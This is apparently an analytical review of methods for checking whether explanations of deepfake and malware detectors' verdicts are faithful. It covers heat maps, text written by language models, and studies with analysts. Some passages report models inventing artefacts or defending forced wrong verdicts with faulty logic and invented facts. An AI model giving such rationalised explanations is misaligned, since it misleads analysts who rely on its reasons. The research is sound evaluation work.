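For edited photographs, one shortcut to this testing is to check whether the map highlights the edited area. Kuturin and colleagues could compare each map with the edited area because the editing tools in their study received a mask marking what to change. One measure, pixel AP, treats each pixel as a separate guess about what was edited and gives higher scores to maps that rank the edited pixels highest. Another, the pointing game, counts how often the map's highest value falls inside the mask.

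| Map | Pixel AP | Peak inside the edit | Beats random in the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 44% | yes |
| Centre blob (control) | 0.462 | 56% | no |
| Edge outline (control) | 0.380 | 65% | no |
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 42% | yes |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 61% | yes |
| Random (control) | 0.170 | 8% | – |
| Pool decomposition | 0.138 | 24% | yes |

The plain edge outline scored higher in the pointing game than every explanation method that produced a usable map for all 200 photographs. RISE scored 80%, but only five of its maps contained any positive relevance. The centre blob matched the best explanation method on pixel AP. Neither control uses the detector, so a good score on these measures is weak evidence of what the detector used.

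Conversely, pool decomposition beat the random map in the removal test on both sets of photographs, but overlapped with the edited areas less than the random map did. It probably found evidence outside those areas that the detector used.

Most of the centre blob's success comes from large edits, which almost inevitably cover the middle of a picture. On 58 photographs with small edits, covering 1% to 5% of the frame, the region ensemble scored 0.336 and the centre blob 0.290. On the eight photographs with edits covering more than 35%, the centre blob scored higher, at 0.925 against 0.743. A test of localisation should therefore report results for small edits separately, especially since forgers usually have reason to change as little as possible.

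The masks also do not show exactly which areas changed. When the researchers compared the photographs before and after editing, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask for GPT Image 2, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two tools. In 37 of the 368 edited photographs, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside. A map that highlights an area outside the mask may therefore still correctly mark part of the edit.

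An evaluation of a system that shows these maps to users also has to count the edits the system misses. If every missed edit scores zero, the ensemble's pixel AP drops from 0.466 to 0.200. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that they would offer users their map to locate edits, not to explain the verdict, which is a fair reading of their results.

### Better detectors, better explanations

The results were quite different for the intermediate detector, which had learned to recognise the conversion program. It classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as genuine, and on these no map beat the random one. When a detector gives nearly the same low score to every picture, removing any region changes the score little, so the test has almost nothing to measure. The failure therefore reflects the detector more than the explanation methods.

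On this detector, the sign of the result reversed for all three methods based on superpixels when the researchers filled the removed regions with the average colour instead of blurring them. For one method, the advantage over a random map went from −0.755 to +2.359. But with the average colour, all the intervals included zero and a handful of pictures dominated the averages. The method with +2.359 beat the random map on only 53 of 120 pictures. The reversal shows that the measurement was unstable on this detector, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison on the final one.

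Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found a more systematic link between accuracy and faithfulness. Biswas applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional detector that was trained on face swaps and tested on fakes from 20 generators. The detector's AUC ranged from 0.43, slightly worse than chance, to 0.95 depending on the generator. To measure faithfulness, Biswas divided each picture into 64 squares, removed them one at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between the squares' importance in the Grad-CAM map and the resulting changes in the detector's score. Across the 20 generators, faithfulness rose almost linearly with AUC (*r* = 0.94).

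Biswas first tried an ordinary deletion curve, which ranked the generators in the opposite order because the probabilities for easily detected fakes were already close to 1. Ranking the squares avoids this problem because compressing the scale does not change the order of the effects.

The correlation of 0.94 describes the trend in faithfulness rather than its level, so Grad-CAM may not be highly faithful even for the easiest generator. The trend may also have little to do with the maps. If a detector barely responds to a certain kind of fake, the effects of removing squares may be mostly noise, and no map could predict their order. Repeating the removal with a different filling and correlating the two sets of effects would show how high a perfect map could score.

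An explanation map is of little use if the detector cannot recognise that kind of forgery. In casework, nobody knows for certain which generator made a disputed picture, but an examiner can test the detector on known fakes from several likely generators and treat the map with suspicion if accuracy varies widely among them.

How a detector is trained may also affect its explanations. In federated training, several organisations train a shared detector without exchanging their data. Each trains a copy on its own files, and a central server averages the weights. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, simulated this with five participants and a convolutional detector for FaceForensics++. A parameter α controlled how evenly the data were divided, with low values giving each participant a very different mix. They computed Grad-CAM maps and measured AOPC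 by replacing the most important pixels with the average colour, 10% at a time. The last column shows how much the most important fifth of each map overlapped with that of the centrally trained detector's map.

| Training | Accuracy | AOPC | Overlap with central detector's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.3% | 0.069 | – |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.7% | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.108 | 0.55 |
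| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.4% | 0.049 | 0.53 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.4% | −0.010 | 0.13 |

Shahid and Mehboob conclude that federated training need not harm explanations and may improve them, as long as the participants' data are not too different. When the data are very different (α = 0.1), the maps' overlap falls to 0.13, close to the 0.11 that two random selections of a fifth of the pixels would produce.

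The breakdown probably happened because the detector had learned very little. FaceForensics++ as used here has five manipulated videos for every genuine one, so if the frames kept that ratio, always answering "fake" would be right about 83% of the time. The detector at α = 0.1 was right less often. Its score also changed very little on most pictures when pixels were removed, which fits a nearly constant output better than the researchers' description of the maps as misleading.

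The apparent improvement at α = 1.0 and 0.5 is less certain. Without a random map for each detector, a higher AOPC may only mean that the detector is more sensitive to grey pixels anywhere in the picture. The averages also include genuine pictures, whose "fake" score is already low and cannot fall much. The researchers divided the data by frame rather than by video, so the detectors may have seen neighbouring frames of the test pictures in training. An organisation that adopts federated training should therefore compare its own detector's maps with random ones before relying on them.

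### Explaining verdicts on speech

An explanation of a speech detector's verdict is easiest for a listener to check when it points to moments in the recording. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) computed relevance over time for a transformer-based detector that takes the raw waveform as input. They compared Grad-CAM, two approximations of SHAP (DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP), and their own new method, GATR.

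GATR follows information through the transformer's attention maps, which record how strongly each slice of the recording draws on every other slice. It starts with a table *R* in which each slice is relevant only to itself, and updates it at every layer *i*:

*R* ← *R* + *Āᵢ* · *R*, with *Āᵢ* = mean over heads of max(0, ∇*Aᵢ* ⊙ *Aᵢ*)

Here *Aᵢ* is a layer's attention map, and ∇*Aᵢ* is the gradient of the class score with respect to it. A layer has several attention maps, called heads, and the formula averages them. Multiplying by the gradient and dropping negative values keeps only the connections that support the class. GATR then averages the rows of *R*, giving more weight to slices with larger gradients in the last layer, and stretches the result to the length of the recording.

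The four methods produced contradictory explanations of the same detector. For one genuine recording from ASVspoof 2019, DeepSHAP put most of the relevance on the parts without speech, while GradientSHAP put it on the speech. Across the whole dataset, Grad-CAM put more relevance on speech and DeepSHAP put more on the parts without it, so a researcher's conclusion could depend on which method they used.

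Grinberg and colleagues tested the maps by replacing parts of each recording with noise of the same overall strength. They used noise instead of silence because the detector's training had included added noise. Replacing the highest-ranked moments should cause many errors, and replacing the lowest-ranked ones should cause few. The table gives the area under the curve of equal error rate against the share replaced, from 10% to 90%. The detector's equal error rate is 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019 and 10.8% on In-the-Wild, a dataset with more realistic recordings.

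| Method | Highest-ranked replaced, ASVspoof (high is good) | Highest-ranked replaced, In-the-Wild (high is good) | Lowest-ranked replaced, ASVspoof (low is good) | Lowest-ranked replaced, In-the-Wild (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATR | 14.6 | 25.8 | **2.2** | **12.7** |
| GradientSHAP | **24.2** | **42.4** | 6.7 | 18.2 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.4 | 39.8 | 10.6 | 23.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.9 | 32.8 | 7.1 | 26.5 |

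GATR was clearly the best at identifying moments that the detector did not need. It was less good at identifying the ones it needed, and came last on In-the-Wild. GradientSHAP led there, perhaps partly because it can assign relevance to single samples of the waveform. Replacing its top 10% may therefore scatter noise through the entire recording, whereas GATR selects longer stretches. Comparing each method with a random ranking of pieces of matching length would separate the effect of scattered noise from the quality of the ranking, but the study has no random control.

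Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR because it scored best on most of their measures. Some of these measures test whether the detector gives the same verdict after the waveform is multiplied by the relevance map. With GATR's maps, the verdict stayed the same in 99.8% of cases on ASVspoof 2019. But a map that gave every moment the same relevance would leave the waveform unchanged and score 100%, so these measures favour broad maps over informative ones. The noise test on the lowest-ranked moments is better evidence for GATR.

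### Partly spoofed recordings

The PartialSpoof speech dataset contains recordings that are partly genuine and partly fake, with labels for each stretch that serve as a rough equivalent of the edit mask. If the detector classifies such a recording as fake, a good explanation should presumably highlight the fake stretches. Three of the four methods assigned more relevance to the fake stretches than to the genuine ones, while GradientSHAP assigned more to the genuine ones.

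The differences are smaller than they appear in the published scores, because Grinberg and colleagues scaled each method's results so that the largest in magnitude was 1 or −1. For the three successful methods, the fake stretches scored 1.00 and the genuine ones about −0.70. These scores measure departures from the average relevance, and the departures cancel out over the whole dataset, as they must, only if about 41% of the time was fake. A map with no information would therefore place about 41% of its relevance in the fake stretches, and the four methods placed between 40% and 45% there.

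A second measure takes as many top-ranked moments as there are fake ones and calculates the percentage of them that are fake. GATR scored 51% and the other methods between 40% and 44%. GATR's ranking therefore contained some information about where the fake speech was, but the other methods' rankings were close to chance. Their maps could still be faithful. The detector might respond, for example, to the joins between genuine and fake speech or to a contrast between two stretches, and a faithful map would then highlight some genuine speech too.

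Grinberg and colleagues also used GATR to test earlier ideas about what distinguishes fake speech from real speech. One study had examined a limited number of recordings by eye and ear and suggested that the artefacts may lie in the vowels. On ASVspoof 2019, unstressed vowels received the most relevance in fake recordings, but consonants came second. On In-the-Wild, all kinds of vowels received about equal relevance and consonants received the least.

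Quiet speech, which includes the moments when a voice starts or stops, was the most important part of fake recordings on ASVspoof 2019 but the least important on In-the-Wild, where loud speech mattered most. For genuine recordings, the parts without speech mattered most on both datasets. Grinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this dependence by adding noise or removing it with software.

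An expert should therefore not tell a court that detectors in general rely on vowels or pauses. Even for this one detector, GATR's explanation changed with the recordings. GATR's accuracy may have changed too, since the detector performed much worse on In-the-Wild.

An attacker can also manipulate heat maps for speech. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) shows that inaudible changes to a recording can distort the map without changing the detector's classification.

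A different approach is to train a model to find the artefacts directly. *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations* (Grinberg et al., 2025) pairs genuine recordings with copies rebuilt by a vocoder, a program that generates sound from acoustic features. It treats the difference between the two spectrograms as the true location of the artefacts and trains a diffusion model to predict that difference from the copy alone. The model located the artefacts better than standard explanation methods did. But it learns from the recordings rather than from a detector's scores, so its map would be the same for any detector. The map can show an examiner where to listen, but finding out what a particular detector relied on still requires testing that detector.

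## Checking explanations written in words by language models

A heat map shows where to look but not what is wrong there. Language models can state the problem in words, for example that a shadow falls the wrong way or that a function hides its calls to Windows. Such an explanation can be false, or it can be true of the evidence but have nothing to do with the detector's verdict.

### Who writes the text and who gives the verdict

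Some systems use a detector to reach a verdict and a separate language model to describe it. In *Explaining Without Forgetting*, Apostolidis, Kaltsios and Mezaris (2026) attached a language model to existing deepfake detectors without changing the detectors' weights. A small adapter network converts the detector's last feature map, location by location, into input for the language model, which also receives the picture. Other systems use a single multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, to write both the verdict and the reasons.

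Only the first arrangement is post-hoc explanation in the strict sense, because a separate method explains a finished detector's verdict. In the second, the detector itself writes the reasons. Those reasons may still be unfaithful, because the text is another output of the network, and the verdict "fake" may not have depended on a shadow that the text mentions. Chen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Judge*, warn that a model may infer plausible artefacts from language patterns instead of from the image. For example, a model that has written "fake" is likely to continue with "inconsistent lighting" whatever the lighting looks like.

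The first arrangement can end up working like the second. The language model that Apostolidis and colleagues attached to the detector gives its own verdict, which matched the detector's on 88.0% to 98.8% of 242 test images, depending on the detector and the image compression. On the remaining images, the text justified the opposite of the verdict it was supposed to explain. Even when the verdicts match, the text may not reflect the detector's evidence, because the language model also sees the picture and can describe an artefact that the detector ignored. Apostolidis and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from checking whether the verdicts matched, they did not measure how faithfully the text reflects that evidence.

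### Similarity to a reference text

The easiest way to score an explanation is to compare it with one that a person wrote. BLEU-4, for instance, measures how many short runs of words the two texts share. But a model can score higher than another on this measure and still classify images less accurately, as Apostolidis and colleagues' results show. They trained their language model, without any detector attached, on human-written answers about deepfake faces. It reached a BLEU-4 score of 0.573, compared with a published 0.498 for AuthGuard, an earlier explainable detector, apparently because it had learned how the annotators write. However, it classified only 74.8% of the images correctly, compared with AuthGuard's 90.8%.

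Even with a detector attached, the model's reasons could differ from those in the reference. For one fake nose, the annotator pointed to the missing pores and fine lines. The model correctly called the nose fake and used much of the same wording, but gave its curved shape as the reason.

*XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026), a collection of one million real and manipulated images with explanations, introduced two stricter scores. EntityScore compares the manipulated objects or regions named in the two texts, and EvidenceScore compares the visual cues cited in them. For each score, a language model checks what share of the items in each text the other text supports, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two shares.

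These scores reveal failures that measures of general similarity miss. One model's F1 score for detection fell from 94.1% on familiar image generators to 33.4% on new ones. BERTScore, which compares the overall meaning of two texts, fell only from 0.702 to 0.646, while EvidenceScore fell from 0.371 to 0.221. The model still wrote fluent explanations in the expected style, but they cited fewer of the right cues. A perfect score is unrealistic, though. When five people independently described the same ten images, their descriptions scored only 0.50 on EntityScore and 0.44 on EvidenceScore against one another.

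### Ratings by people

Narang and colleagues also asked people to compare the collection's generated explanations with human-written ones. The raters preferred the generated text in 61.8% of comparisons and the human text in 30.0%, and the rest were ties. They also preferred the generated text for specificity, by 67.3% to 24.9%, and for avoiding unsupported claims, by 47.3% to 27.2%.

This preference cannot show that the explanations are faithful, because they did not describe a detector's verdict. The models that wrote them received the fake image, the original, the editing instruction and a list of the visible differences. Describing a known edit is much easier than finding an unknown one. The human writers saw both images, but the study does not report giving them the instruction or the list. The result shows that models told what was edited can write descriptions that people like, which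 is useful for producing training data.

*TraceRAG* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to search an app's decompiled code for malicious behaviour and write a report. The researchers counted an app as malicious only if the report identified a malicious behaviour and explained how the code carried it out, so the verdict and the reasons came from the same text. Specialists in Google's Android security team rated reports on 24 apps, giving 31 responses in total. A public collection had flagged all 24 apps as malware.

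Specialists gave the report's basic information about the app, such as its package name and file hash, the highest rating, 4.83 out of 5, but this information does not explain the verdict. The other parts averaged between 3.23 and 3.69. The flagged behaviours matched the specialist's own analysis in 65.5% of 29 responses and did not match in 20.7%. Specialists called the final classification accurate in only 53.3% of 30 responses and were unsure in 30%, although the researchers had measured an accuracy of 96% on 100 apps after correcting outdated labels. The gap may be partly because even specialists find it hard to confirm a verdict from a report.

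Simplifying an explanation can make it clearer without correcting its errors, such as descriptions of artefacts that are not there. *LayLens* uses a language model to simplify the technical explanations of FakeShield, a multimodal forgery detector. In its survey, participants found the simplified text clearer and easier to understand, but their ratings of its accuracy did not change significantly (*p* = 0.30). In *EviDet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested FakeShield on a different collection, in which people had marked the visible artefacts, and measured a hallucination rate of 0.975. FakeShield had not been trained on that collection, so it may do better elsewhere.

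### Checking one claim at a time

A more informative approach splits the explanation into individual claims and checks each one against the evidence. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses a second multimodal model for this, because scores for clarity and specificity don't show whether the artefact described exists. The second model takes the image as input and outputs yes or no, with a confidence score.

*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) applied claim-by-claim checking to malware. It splits a Windows program into functions and uses a language model to convert each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for functions that do similar things. It flags any function whose closest matches in a library of known code come mostly from malware, and calls the program malicious if more than 15% of the functions are flagged. After this decision, another language model compares one flagged function, called the anchor,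 with a close match from the same malware family and describes what they have in common.

Karbab split 500 of these explanations into 2,148 claims. A third language model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked each claim against the code of both functions. It labelled a claim supported if both functions confirmed it, partially supported if it held for the known malware but was hard to recover from the anchor, and unsupported if neither function confirmed it. The model judged each claim three times, and the majority label counted. It found 91.1% of the claims supported, 6.3% partially supported and 2.6% unsupported.

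| What the claim describes | Claims | Supported | Partially supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, constants and loops | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Code structure and use of system functions | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Role in the attack | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |

The rows average 92.1% supported, slightly above the published total. More importantly, errors were most common in claims about the function's role in the attack, which is what an analyst most wants to know. Half of the claims concern registers, constants and loops, which a model can read straight from the code. A system could raise its overall score by adding these easy claims.

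A reverse engineer with 11 years' experience independently labelled 200 of the claims and agreed with the model on 181 (90.5%). Only three of the 19 disagreements were between "supported" and "unsupported". If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full set, a judge that called every claim supported would have agreed about as often. Karbab also reports a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.81, but with that mix of labels, 19 disagreements would give only about 0.4. Either the sample contained many more doubtful claims than the full set, or one of the figures is wrong.

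Karbab also ran a second check that did not need a judge. For 120 explanations of programs whose source code was available, a script searched the code for every algorithm and specific constant the explanations named. Of 527 such references, 11 (2.1%) were not in the source. Typically, the explanation gave a custom routine the name of a well-known algorithm, for example by calling a home-made hash "CRC-32".

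Both checks measure whether the claims about the code are true, but not whether the code they describe caused the verdict. Suppose a program has 100 functions and AsmRAG flags 20 of them, including the anchor. Deleting the anchor leaves 19 flagged functions out of 99, or 19.2%, which is still above the 15% threshold. The program would therefore receive the same verdict without the anchor, even if every claim about the anchor were true.

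The text may not explain why AsmRAG flagged the anchor. Two functions that use the same hash could have similar lists of numbers for another reason, such as the way both use registers. A researcher could test this by rewriting the anchor with a different hash and checking whether AsmRAG still flags it.

### Computing the verdict from the claims

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, made the verdict depend on the claims by design. A language model reads a summary of a program's static features and lists claims about it, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then computes the score:

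*S* = Σ *w*(category) × *m*(severity)

Suspicious use of system functions has a weight *w* of 2.2, a network indicator 1.0 and a benign indicator −1.5. The multiplier *m* rises from 0.55 for severity 1 to 1.5 for severity 5. Suppose the model makes one claim of each kind, with severities of 4, 2 and 3. The score is 2.2 × 1.25 + 1.0 × 0.75 − 1.5 × 1.0 = 2.00. The threshold for "suspicious" was 1.75 for one of the language models, so the program would trigger an alert. Removing the network claim would lower the score to 1.25 and change the verdict to "benign".

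This transparency made the verdicts less accurate. Choi also asked six language models for a verdict directly, giving them the same information about 1,195 programs, and the direct verdicts were more accurate for every model, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The claim-based verdicts were also somewhat less consistent between runs. In a test of three models on 59 programs, all ten runs gave the same claim-based verdict for 50.0% to 86.2% of programs, depending on the model and the type of program, compared with 63.3% to 93.1% for direct verdicts.

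An examiner can still reproduce the calculation from stored claims. Choi recomputed all 9,456 archived verdicts exactly, including those from two models that were no longer available, but did not check whether the claims were true. The formula shows how the claims produce the verdict, but not why the language model made a particular claim or gave it a severity of 4 instead of 2, so the faithfulness of the claims remains an open question.

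### Changing the evidence that the text cites

A direct test of faithfulness would change the evidence that the text cites and check whether the verdict changes, as in a removal test. The control would be to change an equally large piece of uncited evidence. Choi ran a similar test by removing indicators, such as web addresses, from the programs' summaries. The share of malware that triggered an alert fell by 29.2 percentage points for the claim-based verdicts and by 10.0 for the direct ones. But Choi chose these indicators in advance, so the experiment does not test the reasons given for any particular verdict.

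Research on automated fact-checking offers more precise test designs. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) keeps the claim fixed and replaces only the evidence passage. In one version of its system, the verdict followed the new evidence in about 46% of cases. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) alters the written justification instead. Corrupting it reduced the model's accuracy to 57.3%, so the verdict depended on the text. When the researchers forced a wrong verdict, the model often defended it, using faulty logic in 37% of cases and invented facts in 13%.

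*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) applies this idea to network traffic. Several tools classified each connection, the researchers corrupted some of the results, and a language model then weighed them. When the model adopted a corrupted label, 95% of its written explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. The corruption had changed that number, so the stated reason was probably the real one.

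In another version, the model also received a trust score from a check that compares the connection with similar ones. In 307 cases it adopted the corrupted label although the trust score pointed to the correct one, and 88% of its reasons cited the check as support for the wrong label. A fixed rule that used the same score never made this mistake. These reasons were false but may still have been faithful, since the model could have reached its verdict by misreading the score. Reversing the score without changing the other results would show whether the verdict depended on it.

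For images, EviDet comes closest to a complete test. Its detector divides a picture into 1,024 patches and computes an evidence map that gives some of them more weight in the verdict. Zhang and colleagues measured the map's sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using the detector's "fake" probability as the score, and compared it with other rankings of the same patches:

| Ranking of patches | Sufficiency: fall when keeping only the top patches (low is good) | Comprehensiveness: fall when removing the top patches (high is good) |
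|---|---|---|
| EviDet's evidence map | 0.065 | **0.788** |
| Attention map | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| Random | **0.062** | 0.054 |

Removing the patches that the map ranked highest had far more effect than removing random ones, which is strong evidence that this detector relies on them. Keeping random patches preserved the score as well as keeping the highest-ranked ones, probably because a random selection includes some of the decisive patches. The detector's training rewarded it for passing this kind of test, so the result does not apply to ordinary detectors.

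A language model then writes the explanation from the detector's features, its verdict and the map. To make the text depend on the map, EviDet computes the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the map (*p*) and once with the map set to zero (*p*₀), and favours words with a high value of

log *p* + (log *p* − log *p*₀)

Suppose "lighting" has a probability of 0.30 with or without the map, while "edge" has 0.20 with it and 0.05 without it. "Lighting" scores −1.20 and "edge" scores −0.22, so EviDet ranks "edge" higher even though it is less likely. On the collection with marked artefacts, this step lowered the hallucination rate from 0.726 to 0.540.

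These experiments test the map against the detector and the text against artefacts that people can see, but they do not test whether the artefacts named in the text affected the verdict. EviDet's detector also looks for faint changes in fine detail that appear when it shrinks and restores a picture, and people would be unlikely to mark these as artefacts. An accurate description of such a change could therefore count as a hallucination, while a description of a visible flaw would count as correct even if the flaw did not affect the verdict. To test whether the named artefacts mattered, researchers could locate each one, remove the patches that contain it, and compare the fall in the detector's score with the fall from removing the same number of patches elsewhere.

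## Testing whether explanations help analysts

Even a faithful explanation may not be useful, so researchers also have to compare people's decisions with and without it. The detector must be wrong on some of the test cases, because otherwise people could get every case right just by agreeing with it.

### Three groups and some wrong verdicts

The simplest adequate experiment has three groups of analysts. The first judges the cases without the detector, the second sees the detector's score, and the third sees the score and an explanation. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of the score, and comparing the second and third measures the effect of the explanation. Without the second group, researchers would credit the explanation with the score's effect.

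Besides accuracy and time, researchers need to record how often people accept the detector's wrong verdicts (over-reliance) and reject its right ones (under-reliance). The invented figures below show how an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people accept more of the detector's verdicts. The last two columns give people's accuracy when the detector is right in 80% of cases and when it is right in only 50%, as might happen with a new kind of forgery.

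| What people see | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Accuracy, detector 80% right | Accuracy, detector 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| Score and explanation A | 95% | 85% | 79% | 55% |
| Score and explanation B | 85% | 25% | 83% | 80% |

Explanation A makes people accept nearly every verdict. It raises their accuracy by five points on familiar forgeries and lowers it by ten on the new kind. Explanation B helps people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, so it is useful for both kinds of forgery. The detector's own accuracy belongs in the comparison too, because someone who accepted every verdict would score 80% on the familiar forgeries, slightly more than people with explanation A.

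A fourth group could see the score with an explanation that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a heat map that always highlights the centre of the picture. If this group did as well as the third, the content of the real explanation would have made no difference. The mix of cases also matters, because people who see an attack in half their cases may become quicker to suspect one than analysts whose alerts are nearly all harmless.

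Ratings of trust or satisfaction cannot replace these measurements. Trust is useful when it is high for right verdicts and low for wrong ones, but a single rating at the end of a session mixes the two. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a 13-person test of an assistant for investigating intrusion alerts. Participants classified 86.5% of alerts correctly in one condition and 65.4% in another, but their average trust was slightly higher in the second (5.23, against 4.95), so anyone who had collected only the ratings would have chosen the worse display.

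### What practitioners ask for

Interviews can show which decisions people want help with, but they do not measure those decisions. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues asked 18 security practitioners about four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, the detector's confidence, similar earlier cases, and relevant events from the history of the file or address. For each kind, 14 to 16 participants expected it to be helpful, but only three to seven had come across it in their work, so most of these answers were predictions. Only two of the 18 had the job title of security analyst, and seven were managers.

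Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right. Highlighted features suit this purpose because experts can compare them with the features they would have considered themselves. Nine wanted to understand the event, which often required information that a list of features does not contain. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's engine warning light, which signals a fault without showing what to repair. Participants asked who was behind an attack, how it related to earlier events, and which addresses or ports to block.

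Participants disagreed about recommended actions. One participant's organisation already had approved procedures for common incidents, which a tool's suggestions might contradict. Another feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Mink and colleagues also found that incorrect classifications, especially false alarms, did more than a lack of explanations to deter practitioners from using machine learning. In other interviews about SHAP and LIME, analysts in operations centres thought the features these methods highlighted could give them valuable information about an alert.

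Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people working in security operations centres and interviewed 24. When an alert first came in, the interviewees wanted a short summary, known signs of an attack and the next steps, and they rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores. For a failed login, for example, the researchers suggest replacing a highlighted log entry with three facts: the same address had tried several machines, the username did not exist on this one, and the pattern matched a known campaign. These facts help an analyst judge the alert, but a detector that had seen only the log entry could not have used them, so they would not faithfully explain its decision.

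Some answers also suggest a risk of over-reliance. Participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. One analyst expected to save time even with extra information that was right only 60% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues report that average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes in a simulated test of their own explanation design. They don't give the number of participants or the accuracy of the decisions, so the faster decisions may also have been less accurate.

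Explanations also take time and effort to read. Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed 12 security professionals for *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* and concluded that explanations shift mental effort rather than remove it. Analysts spend less time on raw events and more on confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where the data came from. If each explanation takes 20 seconds to read, a team that reads one for each of 1,000 alerts a day spends about five and a half hours on them.

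### An explanation tool that analysts rarely opened

People may ask for different things in an interview than they use at work. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot deployment with a team of 11 analysts at a large company. The team already had a classifier for PDF files and document macros. The researchers added a chart of the ten features that most influenced each verdict. They computed each feature's influence with TreeSHAP, so the classifier was presumably based on decision trees rather than a deep network. They then used the system's logs to see what the analysts did, without interrupting them.

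The logs cover 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the existing, plainer explanation for two of the nine alerts promoted before the change, and the new one for two of the eight promoted after it.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues write that the tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but their data cannot show whether it did. They recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier but did not establish which was right. Analysts agreed with it in 15 of the 17 cases and disagreed in one, and in the remaining case the classifier was uncertain. The timings are also uninformative. Cases in which analysts opened an explanation took 85 minutes on average before the change and 724 minutes after it, but each average covers only two cases, and one of the later ones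 stayed open for almost a day. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust.

The low use is still a real finding, and the researchers give several reasons for it. Analysts had to expand a menu to see the chart, which was in a different program from the one where they recorded their conclusions. Some had missed the training session. More fundamentally, the classifier was only one of several sources of evidence, which often contradicted one another. An analyst could learn more by looking at the suspicious file than by studying why one source had flagged it.

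The researchers then interviewed three people who maintained the classifier and found them much more interested in its reasons. These maintainers look for wrong predictions, decide which files to add to the training data and retrain the model. But the chart did not fully meet their needs either. All three wanted a measure of the classifier's confidence, which the chart lacked. It also showed only ten features out of a long list, so they could not see how the total evidence for "malicious" compared with the total for "benign".

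### Experiments with security alerts

A controlled experiment can ensure that people see the explanation. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each person judged four alerts with each of four displays. The first showed only the system's confidence. The second gave two or three sentences of reasoning. The third gave a counterfactual, such as what the system would have recommended if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The fourth showed the confidence and gave the reasoning on request.

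| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust rating (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence and reasoning | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The first and last rows come close to the comparison that matters, between scores with and without an explanation. The explanation was associated with a gain of 17 percentage points, from about 62 correct decisions out of 96 to about 79, with less than a second of extra time. Of the studies described here, this is the most favourable result for explanations of security alerts.

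The experiment provides limited evidence about post-hoc explanation. A language model produced the recommendations and reasons from a fixed template. The explanations were not computed from a trained detector, so the results are not evidence about SHAP or any other attribution method. The sentences may also have helped by drawing attention to decisive facts about the alert, whatever the system had based its recommendation on. The experiment had no unaided condition. Rajhans rotated the order of the displays but does not report whether each alert appeared with every display. If it did not, some displays may have had easier alerts. Rajhans works for a security vendor and presents the findings as preliminary.

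The paper also does not measure over-reliance. It does not report how often the recommendations were wrong or how people responded when they were. It describes the changed decisions as justified, but the logged count includes every change of mind, including any from a right answer to a wrong one. Its "trust calibration" measure is a questionnaire score, but measuring calibration would require comparing trust with correctness. Rajhans does observe that novices sometimes accepted the written reasoning uncritically.

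The ContextBuddy experiment deliberately included wrong verdicts. The ContextBuddy assistant selects groups of network features for an analyst to look at, and SHAP values show how those features count for and against each type of attack. Each of the 13 participants classified four alerts in each of three conditions. In every set of four, the model had classified one attack and one harmless event correctly with high confidence, raised one false alarm and missed one attack.

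| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Correct on false alarms | Correct on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 65.4% | 187 | 0% | 84.6% |
| Selected features | 86.5% | 142 | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Selected features, with the option to change them | 65.4% | 183 | 0% | 61.5% |

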